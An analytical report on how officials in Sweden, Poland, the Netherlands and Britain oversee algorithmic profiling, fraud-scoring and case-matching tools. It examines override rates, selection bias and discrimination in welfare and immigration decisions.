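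The best evidence on how much the recommendation influenced officers comes from jobseekers whose scores fell close to the cutoff. Those just above and just below it were nearly identical, but the software recommended independent search for one group and a programme for the other. If officers had given the recommendation any weight, the share they sent to search alone should have jumped at the cutoff. Rambjer found no jump, so in borderline cases officers decided as they would have without the software, even though they agreed with it in more than 86 per cent of all cases.

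### Estimating what the software would have achieved alone

If officers are good at spotting who needs help, the people they leave to search alone should mostly find work. Rambjer therefore compared the share of these people who were in full-time work within six months with the share there would have been if the software had selected the same number of people to search alone. The selective labels problem complicates this comparison, because the software would have selected some people whom officers sent to programmes, and nobody knows how they would have fared without a programme.

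Rambjer's solution uses the differences between officers, who left between 71 and 97 per cent of their jobseekers to search alone. She took everyone with a score above a given cutoff, all of whom the software would leave alone. In an invented example, 60 per cent of this group found work under officers who left 80 per cent of it alone, and 58 per cent did under officers who left 90 per cent alone. Extending the trend suggests that 56 per cent would have found work under an officer who left the whole group alone, and this is the estimate for the software. Rambjer repeated this for many cutoffs so that she could compare each officer with the software when both left the same share of jobseekers alone.

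The method depends on the near-random allocation of jobseekers and on the trend continuing in a straight line. Little can be concluded from the data without the second assumption. When Rambjer assumed only the best and worst possible outcomes for the missing people, the range was wide enough to include both the officers' results and her estimate for the software.

Only 20 per cent of officers did better than the software at matching help to need. On average, the people whom officers did not place in a programme were 1.3 percentage points less likely to find work than those the software would have left out. The three-month rule probably makes the officers look better than they were. Someone who finds a job in the second month never starts a programme, so the study usually counts her among those left out, while someone still out of work may start a programme and leave that group.

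The paper is inconsistent about whether officers did better than chance. According to the text, their result was 0.5 points lower than under random assignment, but the results table shows it 0.5 points higher. The table's figure is the one to use, because it fits both the finding that 71 per cent of officers did better than chance and the paper's other figures, in which the software beat chance by 1.8 points and officers trailed the software by 1.3.

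The software's advantage was small, and the agency had reduced it by raising the cutoff for people who had been unemployed longer, which moved places away from newer jobseekers at high risk. If the agency had ranked people by the raw score, the software would have beaten chance by 2.8 points, and fewer than 5 per cent of officers would have outperformed it.

Rambjer also tested whether overrides raised or lowered employment overall, by comparing people who happened to meet officers with high and low override rates. Full-time employment within six months was about 1.4 percentage points lower at the average override rate than at zero. That is roughly one fewer person in work for every ten overrides. The loss was only slightly smaller when Rambjer excluded people still on a programme at six months, who have less time to look for a job.

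At twelve months the estimated loss was about half as large and not statistically significant. The data cover fewer than half as many decisions at that point, so it is unclear whether the loss faded. Total earnings over the twelve months were about 3 per cent lower, though this estimate is significant only when Rambjer adjusts for how often the software recommended independent search to each officer's jobseekers.

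### Why the riskiest jobseeker may not benefit most

The software predicts who will struggle to find work, not whom a programme would help. Rambjer writes the value of giving someone a place as

α(1 − y⁰) + (1 − α)γ

where y⁰ is the person's chance of finding work alone and γ is the amount by which a programme would raise it. The weight α, between 0 and 1, expresses how much policymakers care about need compared with results.

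Suppose a programme would raise Anna's chance of finding work from 20 to 22 per cent and Erik's from 50 to 65 per cent. The software gives the place to Anna because her risk of staying unemployed is higher. An agency that wanted as many people as possible in work would give it to Erik. With these numbers, Erik should get the place whenever α is below about 0.3.

Ranking people by risk is always best only if, without exception, programmes help people more the worse their chances are without one. That assumption is reasonable in the American bail hearings to which economists applied the same method, because detention prevents the most offences among the defendants most likely to offend. It is much less plausible for a language course. So even if the software had predicted risk perfectly, Swedish officers could still have improved on it by spotting people like Erik.

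On the whole, officers do not seem to have picked people who would benefit from programmes. About 11,000 of the roughly 17,500 overrides put people into programmes against the software's advice, so employment should have risen if officers had chosen well. Rambjer infers that they tried to pick people who would benefit but failed, and that programmes harmed the jobseekers they added. The claim of harm goes beyond the evidence, because her estimates for each type of override are too imprecise to distinguish between the types. The follow-up is also short, and Rambjer acknowledges that some programmes may take more than a year to show benefits.

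Officers seem to have had some ability to predict who would soon find work. In 502 cases they kept someone out of job search assistance for that reason, and those people found work at a rate 6.8 percentage points above the estimated average for all jobseekers. This evidence is limited, because Rambjer attributes that reason to only 47 officers. In another 195 cases officers kept someone out because the jobseeker did not want the programme, and those people found work at a rate 32 points below the average. The agency tells officers to consider jobseekers' wishes, but officers can insist on the programme, and a jobseeker who still refuses risks losing benefit.

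The officers who did better than the software had about the same pay and experience as the others, and overrode it slightly less often. Their jobseekers were more likely to be in work after six months. But Rambjer classed these officers as better because the people they left alone found work, so some of the officers may just have been lucky.

### Immigrants and Swedish-born jobseekers

The software recommended programmes for 16.1 per cent of immigrants and 6.6 per cent of natives. Rambjer estimates that the groups' different job prospects explain only part of this gap, and treats the remaining 7 percentage points as a bias in favour of immigrants, on the assumption that a programme place is a benefit. Officers reduced the bias, mainly by sending more natives to programmes, and the final shares were 15.3 per cent of immigrants and 12.7 per cent of natives.

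Officers overrode the software more often for immigrants (18 per cent of cases) than for natives (12 per cent), but the share of immigrants in programmes hardly changed because the overrides that added immigrants and those that removed them almost cancelled out.

The size of the bias depends on how it is measured, and Rambjer's measure is debatable. Rambjer compares the groups' average prospects, but the software recommends programmes only for the 9 per cent or so of people at the bottom. A modest difference in averages can produce a large difference in the share of each group that falls there. If scores followed a bell curve, a gap of half a standard deviation between the averages could put 6.6 per cent of one group and about 16 per cent of the other below the same line. Some of the estimated bias may therefore be a correct prediction about the people with the worst prospects.

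Overrides were associated with lower employment at six months for natives, while the effect for immigrants was not statistically significant. Rambjer concludes that the fairer allocation disadvantaged natives. However, the data included only a third as many immigrants as natives, and the two estimates are close enough that the effect could be the same for both groups. Officers also raised men's share of programme places more than women's, which by the same measure introduced a bias against women.

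In April 2023 the agency replaced the software with a more accurate version. Officers can now override any recommendation without a committee, and the screen lists the facts that most influenced the prediction. Rambjer's results are from the earlier arrangement.

### Poland's three profiles

Polish job centres used profiling software from 2014 to 2019. Employment programmes had too few places, and about 90 per cent of the unemployed were in groups with legal priority for those places. The labour ministry had little direct power over job centres, which belonged to local government, and used the software to regain some control over who got a place.

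The software sorted people into three profiles. People in profile I mostly got help finding vacancies, while those in profile II had access to the widest range of programmes. Those in profile III did not have to look for work, but they lost access to all regular programmes, and the outsourced services meant for them hardly existed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska add in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling took away the right of appeal.

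Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, used internal documents that the watchdog Panoptykon Foundation had obtained through the courts to reconstruct how the software worked. The software took eight answers from existing records, and the officer chose the other sixteen from fixed lists while interviewing the jobseeker. Each answer scored 0 to 8 points. The software weighted and added the points, then compared the total with fixed boundaries.

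Officers had the final say but corrected fewer than 4 per cent of profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur take this figure from *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), a study of how job-centre staff supervised the software.

One reason for the low rate is that officers had to write a justification only if they rejected the proposed profile, as supervisors in Allegheny did with mandatory flags. *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services* (Körtner and Bonoli, 2021) reports that Danish caseworkers collectively rejected a profiling tool because they were uncomfortable having to justify going against it. The justification requirement can't fully explain the low rate, though, because Swedish officers also had to give a reason for overriding job search assistance, and they still overrode it about 40 per cent of the time.

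Polish officers also had an easier way to change the result. They entered two-thirds of the answers themselves, and some chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted. The software then proposed that profile and the officer accepted it, so the records showed agreement.

Other officers deferred to the tool. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, reports that for many staff "the computer was a definitive decision-maker". Some treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and others adjusted it to what the jobseeker wanted.

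That deference may not have come from trust. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. *How context matters* (2025), a study of how welfare staff oversee such software, notes that earlier research focused on people's cognitive limitations. In Poland, the rules and the questionnaire's design seem at least as important.

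An officer who wanted to check a profile had little to check it against. Under the law, help was supposed to be appropriate to the person's needs, but the ministry had tuned the formula to put 20 per cent of people in profile I, 60 per cent in profile II and 20 per cent in profile III. It later revised the target to 15, 70 and 15, which it expected to alter the profiles of hundreds of thousands of people. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had not tried to estimate anyone's chances of finding work. A person's profile could therefore change without any change in her circumstances, because the ministry had moved a boundary.

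The actual shares, according to HIIG, were 2, 65 and 33 per cent, which matched neither target. Officers' choice of answers may partly explain this, although a change in who was unemployed could have had the same effect.

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the system to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against it in 2018 in case K 53/16. The Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, specified which personal data the software could use. It also criticised the questionnaire for changing the factors listed in the regulation. A later government withdrew profiling in 2019. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out that moving the list of data into a statute would have met the Tribunal's main objection but left the mismatch between the formula and the law in place. They do not list how rarely officers disagreed with the software among the grounds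 for the ruling.

### Swiss advice and Flemish counsellors

A Swiss pilot tried the remedy that Rambjer's argument about Anna and Erik suggests. Its software estimated how well each type of programme would work for a particular jobseeker, and researchers randomly chose which caseworkers received the estimates. Rambjer reports that the pilot found no significant difference in employment, but that the caseworkers largely ignored the estimates. The pilot therefore could not show whether the advice was any good, and Switzerland discontinued the system.

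Körtner and Bonoli describe another Swiss tool, in the canton of Fribourg, which rated how easily people would find work so that caseworkers could spend more time on the difficult cases. Caseworkers instead put more effort into the people rated easy to place. Körtner and Bonoli suggest this may have been because agencies often judge staff by how many people they place in jobs. An override rate would not have shown this, because caseworkers could accept every rating and still use it for the opposite purpose.

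*Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) found that counsellors in Flanders appeared to know useful things about jobseekers' prospects that the risk score did not capture. The employment service used the score to assign only a small fraction of the people in the study. Rambjer objects that the Flemish comparison does not account for the effect of counsellors' own decisions on who found work. Her Swedish data still give the finding some support, because officers who wrote that someone would soon find a job were right more often than chance. Overall, though, Swedish officers' overrides were associated with fewer people in work six months later.

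## The Netherlands: welfare fraud scores and the investigations that followed

Swedish and Polish employment officers could reject what the software proposed for a jobseeker. Dutch agencies have used software at an earlier stage, to choose whose benefits to investigate, and left the decision about the benefit to a caseworker. In *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, Rotterdam argues that the chance of bias is limited because its model only determined whom the city invited to an interview. A caseworker can correct what happens to the people she is asked to investigate, but she can't spare them the investigation or check the people the software passed over.

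### How Rotterdam chose whom to call in

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people, too many to interview regularly. In 2017 it began ranking them with a machine-learning model built by the consulting firm Accenture, and city staff took over the model's development the next year. WIRED magazine and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later analyzed the model and described it in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

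The model used 315 pieces of information about each recipient to produce a score between 0 and 1, which estimated the chance that something about the person's benefit was wrong. These included age, gender, Dutch language skills and the length of the person's last relationship. Another 54 were caseworkers' judgments, such as how well the person could persuade others.

The city considered anyone in the top 10 per cent high risk. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the city called in an average of about 1,000 people a year because of their scores. It could skip people it had recently investigated. It also invited some people at random and others through themed checks, for example on all men in one postcode.

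An official called an income consultant then investigated whether the person was receiving the right benefit. Some cases needed only bank statements or proof of address, while others led to home visits. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), a privacy assessment of a planned new model, the city says that the official does not know how a person was selected and does the same checks in every case.

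This is a sensible precaution, because a consultant who never sees the score cannot defer to it. A later section describes experiments with Dutch officials that test how a score sways people who can see it. But the consultant also can't tell anyone that the model keeps sending her people with nothing wrong, because she doesn't know which people it sent.

Consultants do not seem to have treated an invitation as proof of fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* says the city had investigated thousands of people with high scores since 2018 and ended the benefits of hundreds of them. Not all of the rest were necessarily cleared, since some may have had their benefits cut or had to repay money.

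In April 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology"). The report found that recipients could not see what part the algorithm had played in their invitation, and warned that using low literacy as a variable could bias the results. Rotterdam changed the model's variables four times, then stopped using it. Lighthouse Reports dates the suspension to mid-2021 and WIRED to late 2021, while according to the register the model has been out of use since early 2022. By January 2023 the city was choosing people at random. It later gave up on a replacement because it could not rule out that facts such as language skills would act as stand-ins for a person's origin.

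### What the reconstruction found

Rotterdam gave the reporters the model and its code after freedom-of-information requests and months of negotiation. It refused to release the training data, but accidentally left it in the source code of a file of charts. The reporters could therefore score the same people repeatedly, changing one characteristic at a time. For example, they scored everyone in the data as a man, then as a woman, and compared the results.

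The table gives the main results. In some comparisons the reporters changed only the characteristics named, and in others they compared real groups, which also differ in other ways.

| Comparison | Chance of a high-risk flag, first group relative to second | Other characteristics held constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Dutch and good Dutch | 2.2 times | Yes |
| Women and men | 1.25 times | Yes |
| Parents and people without children | Slightly over 2 times | No |
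| People with money problems and others | Over 2 times | No |
| A migrant mother and a single Dutch man | Over 5 times | Yes |

Most of the difference for parents came from other characteristics that tend to go with having children. When the reporters changed only whether people had one child, parents were just 9 per cent over-represented among those flagged.

Small differences between people could add up to a much higher risk ranking. The reporters estimated that, among 30,000 people ranked from lowest to highest risk, a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam would be 16,815th, far below the 3,000 at highest risk. If he were instead a woman with two children who had recently left a long relationship and was struggling to pay her bills, he would rank around 28,700th and probably face an investigation. These ranks are approximate because the reporters had to simulate the caseload's scores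 from an average and a spread supplied by the city.

The city's own evaluation ranked age as by far the most important variable in the version of the model used in 2020 and 2021, and the model scored young people highest. According to the register entry, the algorithm did not process age, which cannot be true of that version.

The evidence on accuracy is less clear. According to internal documents, the model was 50 per cent better than random selection, but Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". Both can be roughly right, because a model that ranks most people badly may still find more problems than random selection would among the few people with the highest scores. The city also says that, from 2018 to 2021, investigations prompted by the model more often led to benefits being stopped and repayments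 than random or themed investigations.

Random checks found something wrong in about 21 per cent of cases. If the model really was 50 per cent better on the city's actual caseload, it would have found something wrong in about 31 or 32 per cent. The city would then have a serious argument for using it, because finding 210 incorrect payments would mean investigating 1,000 people chosen at random but only about 667 chosen by the model. That would spare 333 people an investigation that found nothing. But about 68 of every 100 people the model selected would still have had nothing wrong, and they would more often be young, parents or poor speakers of Dutch.

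Rotterdam withheld the results of the individual investigations, so the reporters could not test whether the groups flagged more often also broke the rules more often. Their work shows which groups faced more checks, but not whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others. The city accepted their overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions.

### Why past investigations are a poor measure of fraud

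The model learned from 12,707 people whom the city had previously investigated. Investigators had found a violation in about half of these cases, compared with about a fifth in random checks. The rates differ because the city chose most of these people in non-random ways, including through anonymous tips and themed checks.

Suppose that 20 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women have a payment error. If the city investigates men at random and women only after a tip, and half the tips are right, its records will show errors for 20 per cent of the men it investigated and 50 per cent of the women. A model trained on those records would estimate women's risk at more than double men's. This is the selective labels problem again, and more records collected in the same way would not fix it. Rotterdam declined to say in detail how it had selected the people in its data, so the reporters could not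 establish which groups this affected.

Some groups were barely represented. The data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet being young raised the score more than any other factor.

The records also do not separate honest mistakes from deliberate fraud. Dutch law requires people on welfare to report even small changes in their income or living situation immediately, through a process that many do not understand. A model trained to predict violations may therefore mostly find people who struggle with forms. If the purpose is to correct payments before a debt builds up, as Rotterdam says, finding these people may help them, but trouble with forms is a bad reason to treat them as suspects.

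Caseworkers contributed to the scores without knowing it. They could write comments about a client, and the model counted any comment as 1 and a blank field as 0. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as a note saying the opposite. The manual for caseworkers did not mention that the fraud model used their notes. Staff at the Danish job centre deliberately kept unkind labels out of the file, but Rotterdam's caseworkers had no reason to think that a friendly remark could do harm.

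The city built a new model every year from the latest investigations, including those that the previous model had prompted, so a skewed selection one year could affect the next year's scores. It planned to build the replacement using only randomly chosen cases, which would have dealt with the selection problem but not the mixing of mistakes and fraud.

However, the city was wrong to also claim that a model trained this way is "by definition" more effective than random selection, because a model can learn patterns from old cases that do not hold for new ones. The city set a very low standard for the replacement, which had to be at least 1 per cent better than choosing people at random.

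### What a careful caseworker cannot put right

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 people on welfare, and 200 in each are receiving the wrong amount. The software flags 200 people in the first district and 100 in the second, and picks no better than chance within each. The consultants then judge every case correctly. They find 40 incorrect payments and clear 160 people in the first district, and find 20 and clear 80 in the second.

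No consultant made a mistake, but innocent people in the first district were twice as likely to be investigated (160 out of 800, compared with 80 out of 800). People there with incorrect payments were also twice as likely to have to repay money. A manager who counted the violations would find twice as many in the first district and might conclude that its residents were less honest.

The consultants also cleared 240 of the 300 people flagged. If a flag means that the payment is probably wrong, they overrode the software 80 per cent of the time, which is good evidence that they were not rubber-stamping its flags. But the city still investigated those 240 people for nothing. Wherever software picks cases for checking, as some British benefit and immigration tools in the next section do, a high override rate can likewise reflect both independent judgement and needless investigations.

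Investigations are hard on the people who go through them. Investigators searched one Rotterdam mother's laundry, counted the toothbrushes and asked her intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint. Another woman, whom Pulitzer Center calls Imane, brought the wrong bank statements to a meeting and refused to log in to her account in front of officials. They suspended her benefit until she sent the right statements two days later. The suspension would look like a quickly corrected problem in the city's records, but Imane said, "It took me two years to recover from this."

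Agencies have to check some people, and every way of choosing them has drawbacks. Random selection spreads the burden equally, but more investigations find nothing if a model would have chosen better. Until 2007, Amsterdam treated applicants equally by visiting all of them at home, so officials inspected the homes of thousands of people with nothing to hide. A score could reduce the number of innocent people investigated. Whether that justifies placing more of the burden on young parents or migrants is a political decision, which a consultant cannot make by handling each file carefully.

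### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's problems when it began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is based on the city's records and several versions of the model. Rotterdam's model scored people already on welfare, while Smart Check scored new applications. When someone applied, a caseworker looked for irregularities and could send the file to the investigations department. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped that the software would eventually take over the caseworkers' initial check, flag fewer people and find more applications with major errors.

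Smart Check had extensive safeguards. It used only 15 facts, such as a person's assets and whether they had received benefits before, and a type of model whose predictions people can trace. The team left out gender, nationality and age, along with postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all approved. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables but still wanted the project stopped. The council thought scoring everybody was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

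Amsterdam also measured the bias of its own staff, which few agencies do. It defined fairness as investigating innocent people from different groups at similar rates. The table shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged.

| Who selected the applications | More likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch nationals and women |
| First version of the model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
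| Adjusted model, in tests | No difference between Dutch and non-Dutch nationals |
| Adjusted model, in the live pilot | Dutch nationals, women and people with children |

The first version of the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team corrected this by giving less weight in training to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made meaningful errors, and more weight to similar cases involving Western applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city, objected that the model could wrongly flag both groups at similar rates and still treat a smaller group, such as migrant women, unfairly.

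In tests, the adjusted model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The pilot began in spring 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications, each of which a caseworker also reviewed. There, Smart Check was no better than caseworkers at picking the right applications, and it flagged more than before, although the city had built it to flag fewer.

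The reporters do not explain why, but the training data may be part of the reason. Smart Check was trained on 3,400 earlier investigations, so its data mostly covered people whom somebody already found suspicious. In the pilot it scored everyone who applied. The bias may have reversed for the same reason, or partly by chance. For example, if the model flagged 160 of the 1,600 applications and half of those flags were wrongful, the city was comparing groups within only 80 people. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing.

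The published account does not report how often investigators agreed with a flag, or whether caseworkers could see the model's result while reviewing the same file. If they could not see it, they had no opportunity to override it. The pilot shows that software and staff selected cases about equally well, but not how staff would have responded to flags they received every day.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that it would have been hard to justify an algorithm that "contained enormous bias". The city went back to relying on caseworkers, who by its own analysis were also biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, complained that this was "a bit like no decision". The city had spent an estimated €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

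His complaint is fair if bias was the only reason for stopping. But the model led to more people being investigated and was no more reliable at finding problems, so it had no benefit to outweigh its bias, and ending the pilot was reasonable. The city's handling of its caseworkers is harder to defend. It promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times, and it did not correct the caseworkers as it had corrected the model.

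### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a share of their childcare costs, up to 96 per cent for those with low incomes. In 2013 it adopted a "risk classification model" to look for incorrect claims. When the model selected a family, the tax authority suspended its payments before asking an official to review the file, whereas Rotterdam investigated before cutting any benefit. The tax authority could therefore correct a mistake only after the family had gone without the money.

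According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave points for several dozen risk factors and added them up. An application scored higher the more it resembled past incorrect ones. The tax authority automatically approved low-scoring applications and sent those with the highest scores to officials. Not being a Dutch citizen raised an application's score. The Dutch government replied that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This is unconvincing, because two applications that differed only in citizenship would have received different scores.

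Officials were not told why the model had given a file a high score. A reviewer could not tell whether the score reflected something odd in the parent's paperwork or mostly a foreign passport, so she could not discount the passport's effect and did not know what to check. In Allegheny, staff could at least look up much of the family history used in the score. The parents could not help the Dutch reviewers, because the tax authority asked them for more evidence but consistently refused to explain what was missing or wrong.

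The rules made this much worse, because almost any defect could ruin a family. A missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution could lead the tax authority to reclaim all the benefit it had paid. Poorer parents often owed the most because they had received the most. If the authority had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, it assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and she lost the right to repay in instalments. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the costs of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to keep reclaiming.

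These rules and policies account for much of the harm. The government had been tightening enforcement since 2011, two years before it introduced the model. If officials had picked the same number of files at random, parents with small errors would still have faced demands for tens of thousands of euros. Even a conscientious reviewer who applied the rules would have produced some of these results. If the rules had only required parents to correct small errors, a biased model would still have caused foreign parents' payments to be suspended more often, but far fewer families would have lost their homes.

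The model affected who faced those rules, and the lack of explanations made its choices harder to challenge. Amnesty International calls the model "a small but important" aspect of the scandal. Nobody seems to have established how many of the tens of thousands of parents falsely accused of fraud were selected by the model. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the government promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000.

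Removing the software would not have ended the discrimination, because officials also selected people by nationality themselves. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

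## Britain: matched medical codes and recommended immigration action

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, is testing software that chooses whom to investigate, much as Rotterdam's did. Two other British tools make proposals that an official accepts or changes. One assigns a code to a claimant's medical condition, and staff can correct the code without giving a reason. The other recommends immigration enforcement action, and staff must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation.

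### Choosing Universal Credit claims to review

Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age who are out of work or on low pay. In a Targeted Case Review, staff check a claim to make sure the payment is right. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) confirmed in 2026 that it was testing a machine-learning model to help pick claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

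A DWP spokesperson said that a member of staff will always make the decision on a selected case. The minister Andrew Western (2025) had already told Parliament, in the written answer *Social Security Benefits*, that the department does not use AI to replace human judgement in determining or denying a payment. Both statements concern the final decision, which comes after the claimant has gone through the review. It is unclear whether an official can look at a selected claim and decide not to open a review, which would be the nearest thing to an override. Sarah Healey, the department's most senior civil servant, said only that the model helps officials to prioritise.

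The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that 21 per cent of reviews identify payment errors, IBTimes UK reports. Since the model is only on trial, most of these reviews were presumably of claims that the department selected in other ways, so 21 per cent is the rate the model has to beat. For the same reason, the £1.7 billion in incorrect payments that the department says the reviews have prevented is not evidence for the model.

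Healey said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected, but the department does not appear to have published what performance it expects. It is also keeping some of the selection criteria confidential, so a claimant cannot tell whether the model selected her because of something odd in her claim or because she resembles people whom earlier DWP tools flagged too often. According to the Lab, those people included older, disabled and non-UK claimants.

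### A matching tool that was usually wrong

Employment and Support Allowance (ESA) is a benefit for people whose disability or illness limits the work they can do. Online applicants describe their condition in their own words, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has to match the description to a coded list of recognised conditions. Since July 2020, software has proposed the match. The DWP describes the software in *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, published in February 2025 in the government's register of algorithms. The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits* notes that this was the DWP's first entry, and that the department had refused a freedom-of-information request for its internal list of AI tools.

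The first version compared spellings and was right 35 per cent of the time. In 2024 the DWP decided to replace it with a small language model that writes no text. The model turns each phrase into a list of 384 numbers and picks the recognised condition whose numbers are closest. Slides by Lianne Anderton, who manages projects in the DWP's automation team, show the difference between the two versions.

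| Claimant wrote | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic fatigue | Chronic renal failure | Fatigue |
| Complex PTSD | Coma | Post-traumatic stress disorder |
| Torn rotator cuff (repair) | Termination of pregnancy | Rotator cuff injury or syndrome |
| Severe asthma | Severe hypertension | Asthma |
| Partial amputation of foot | Partial sight | Amputation part only foot |

The software uses its closest match to register the claim, so the proposed code is already in the benefit system when a member of staff opens the file. That makes it a default. The screen then lists tasks for her, one of which is to check the code against the medical evidence. She must approve the code or correct it, and the DWP mentions no form to fill in if she changes it. After that she decides whether to award the benefit. (In one passage the department describes eligibility as a decision made by the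 system "with the agent overseeing". This is probably careless drafting, because the rest of the entry says that staff decide.)

### When the tool became usually right

The DWP tested the new version on 360 conditions that claimants had entered and found 87 per cent of its matches correct. With a sample that size, the true figure could easily be three or four points higher or lower. The improvement is large either way and saves staff a lot of tedious correction. Whether it also reduces wrong codes in the final records depends on how well staff check the matches.

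The first version got 65 codes wrong in every 100 claims. If staff caught 95 per cent of those mistakes, about three wrong codes got through. The later version gets 13 wrong, so if staff now catch less than 75 per cent, more errors will end up in the records than before, even though the tool is better. The risk is smaller if staff checked the first version less well. If they caught only 80 per cent of its mistakes, 13 wrong codes got through, as many as would get through now if nobody checked at all.

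Checking is likely to get worse for two reasons. Staff who found a mistake in two files out of three had to read every file. Now they find one in about eight, and on a busy day they might approve a long run of codes without finding any. The remaining mistakes are also probably harder to see. Confusing a torn shoulder muscle with a termination of pregnancy is easy to notice, but a model that matches by meaning will tend to choose wrong codes with similar meanings. For example, the DWP counts "Fatigue" as the right match for "chronic fatigue", though some people who write that may have chronic fatigue syndrome, which has its own code. Staff would have to read the medical evidence to find out which condition the person has.

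The DWP says it trains staff to check the result and that they "do not simply accept" it. But it also credits the tool with saving 42,500 hours over 780,000 cases, or a little over three minutes each. Anderton's slides, made when the totals were 40,000 hours and 735,000 cases, give the same average. The DWP seems to have multiplied a fixed allowance by the number of cases, which would mean it credited the first version with saving time even where staff had to replace its answer. If managers now expect staff to save those minutes, staff cannot spend them on checking.

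### The missing error rate

The DWP publishes no error rate for the codes that remain after staff have checked them. It concedes that both the software and the person can make a mistake and leave a wrong code on the record. But it treats the share of codes that staff corrected, 65 per cent, as the share that the first version got wrong. The two are equal only if staff caught every error, and the department gives no evidence that they did.

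The figures for the later version are confusing too. The department says that accuracy is now 91.4 per cent "as a monthly average" and that it constantly reviews this. But in the same entry it says that its planned check of live matches is "still outstanding", because the people running the service seem content with the tool. The department does not normally log what claimants type, since the text may be sensitive, so the source of the monthly figure is unclear. It may be the share of codes that staff left unchanged. In that case it is a concurrence rate, and it would rise if staff stopped checking.

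Measuring the remaining errors would not be difficult. The DWP keeps supporting records for 24 months after it has finished with a claim, so someone could compare a few hundred application forms with the codes that staff approved. The only published figures on officials' mistakes are too broad to help. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* (2026) puts underpayments caused by official error at £1.2 billion in 2024–25 and overpayments at £1 billion, but these cover many benefits and include mistakes by local councils and the tax authority. The committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise public spending, also found that the DWP's work on the causes of error had concentrated on claimants rather than officials.

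### Recommended immigration action

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which people enforcement staff should deal with next, and how. Some units began using it in about 2020, according to PublicTechnology's *Home Office signs £8.5m deal to expand use of immigration casework prioritisation* (2023). IPIC uses rules written by Home Office staff rather than machine learning. The rules include or exclude people with certain characteristics, and the software lists the matches in order of priority.

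The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool after a year of freedom-of-information requests. In *Automating the hostile environment* (2024), the group argues that the design pushes officials towards agreement, because they must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. It adds that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, and asks what would stop those with heavy caseloads from rubber-stamping.

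The claim about explanations is only partly right. According to the Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a user guide for staff who deal with people required to report regularly to the authorities, an official accepts a recommendation by clicking "accept" and then "confirm". To reject it, she must tick at least one reason from a list. She has to write an explanation only if she ticks "reason not listed". Otherwise the box for further detail is optional, though the guide calls it "desirable" to fill it in. Putting a case on hold works in much the same way.

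So the extra work of rejecting a recommendation is usually just ticking a box. Accepting one also creates work, because the official must then book the action in Atlas, the main casework system. An official who wanted to finish the list as fast as possible might well do so by rejecting everything.

The guide tells staff to read the person's data in IPIC and in the main casework systems, especially the notes, before they accept or reject a recommendation. An official who skips this step can accept without leaving any sign that she skipped it, whereas to reject she has to tick something that a manager could later compare with the file. Neither screen requires her to show that she opened the notes.

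### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office described IPIC to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, whose *Decision notice* (2024) reproduces the account. The Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are "encouraged to reject" unsuitable ones, and that there are no targets for how many they accept or reject. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, which someone still has to enter in the casework system.

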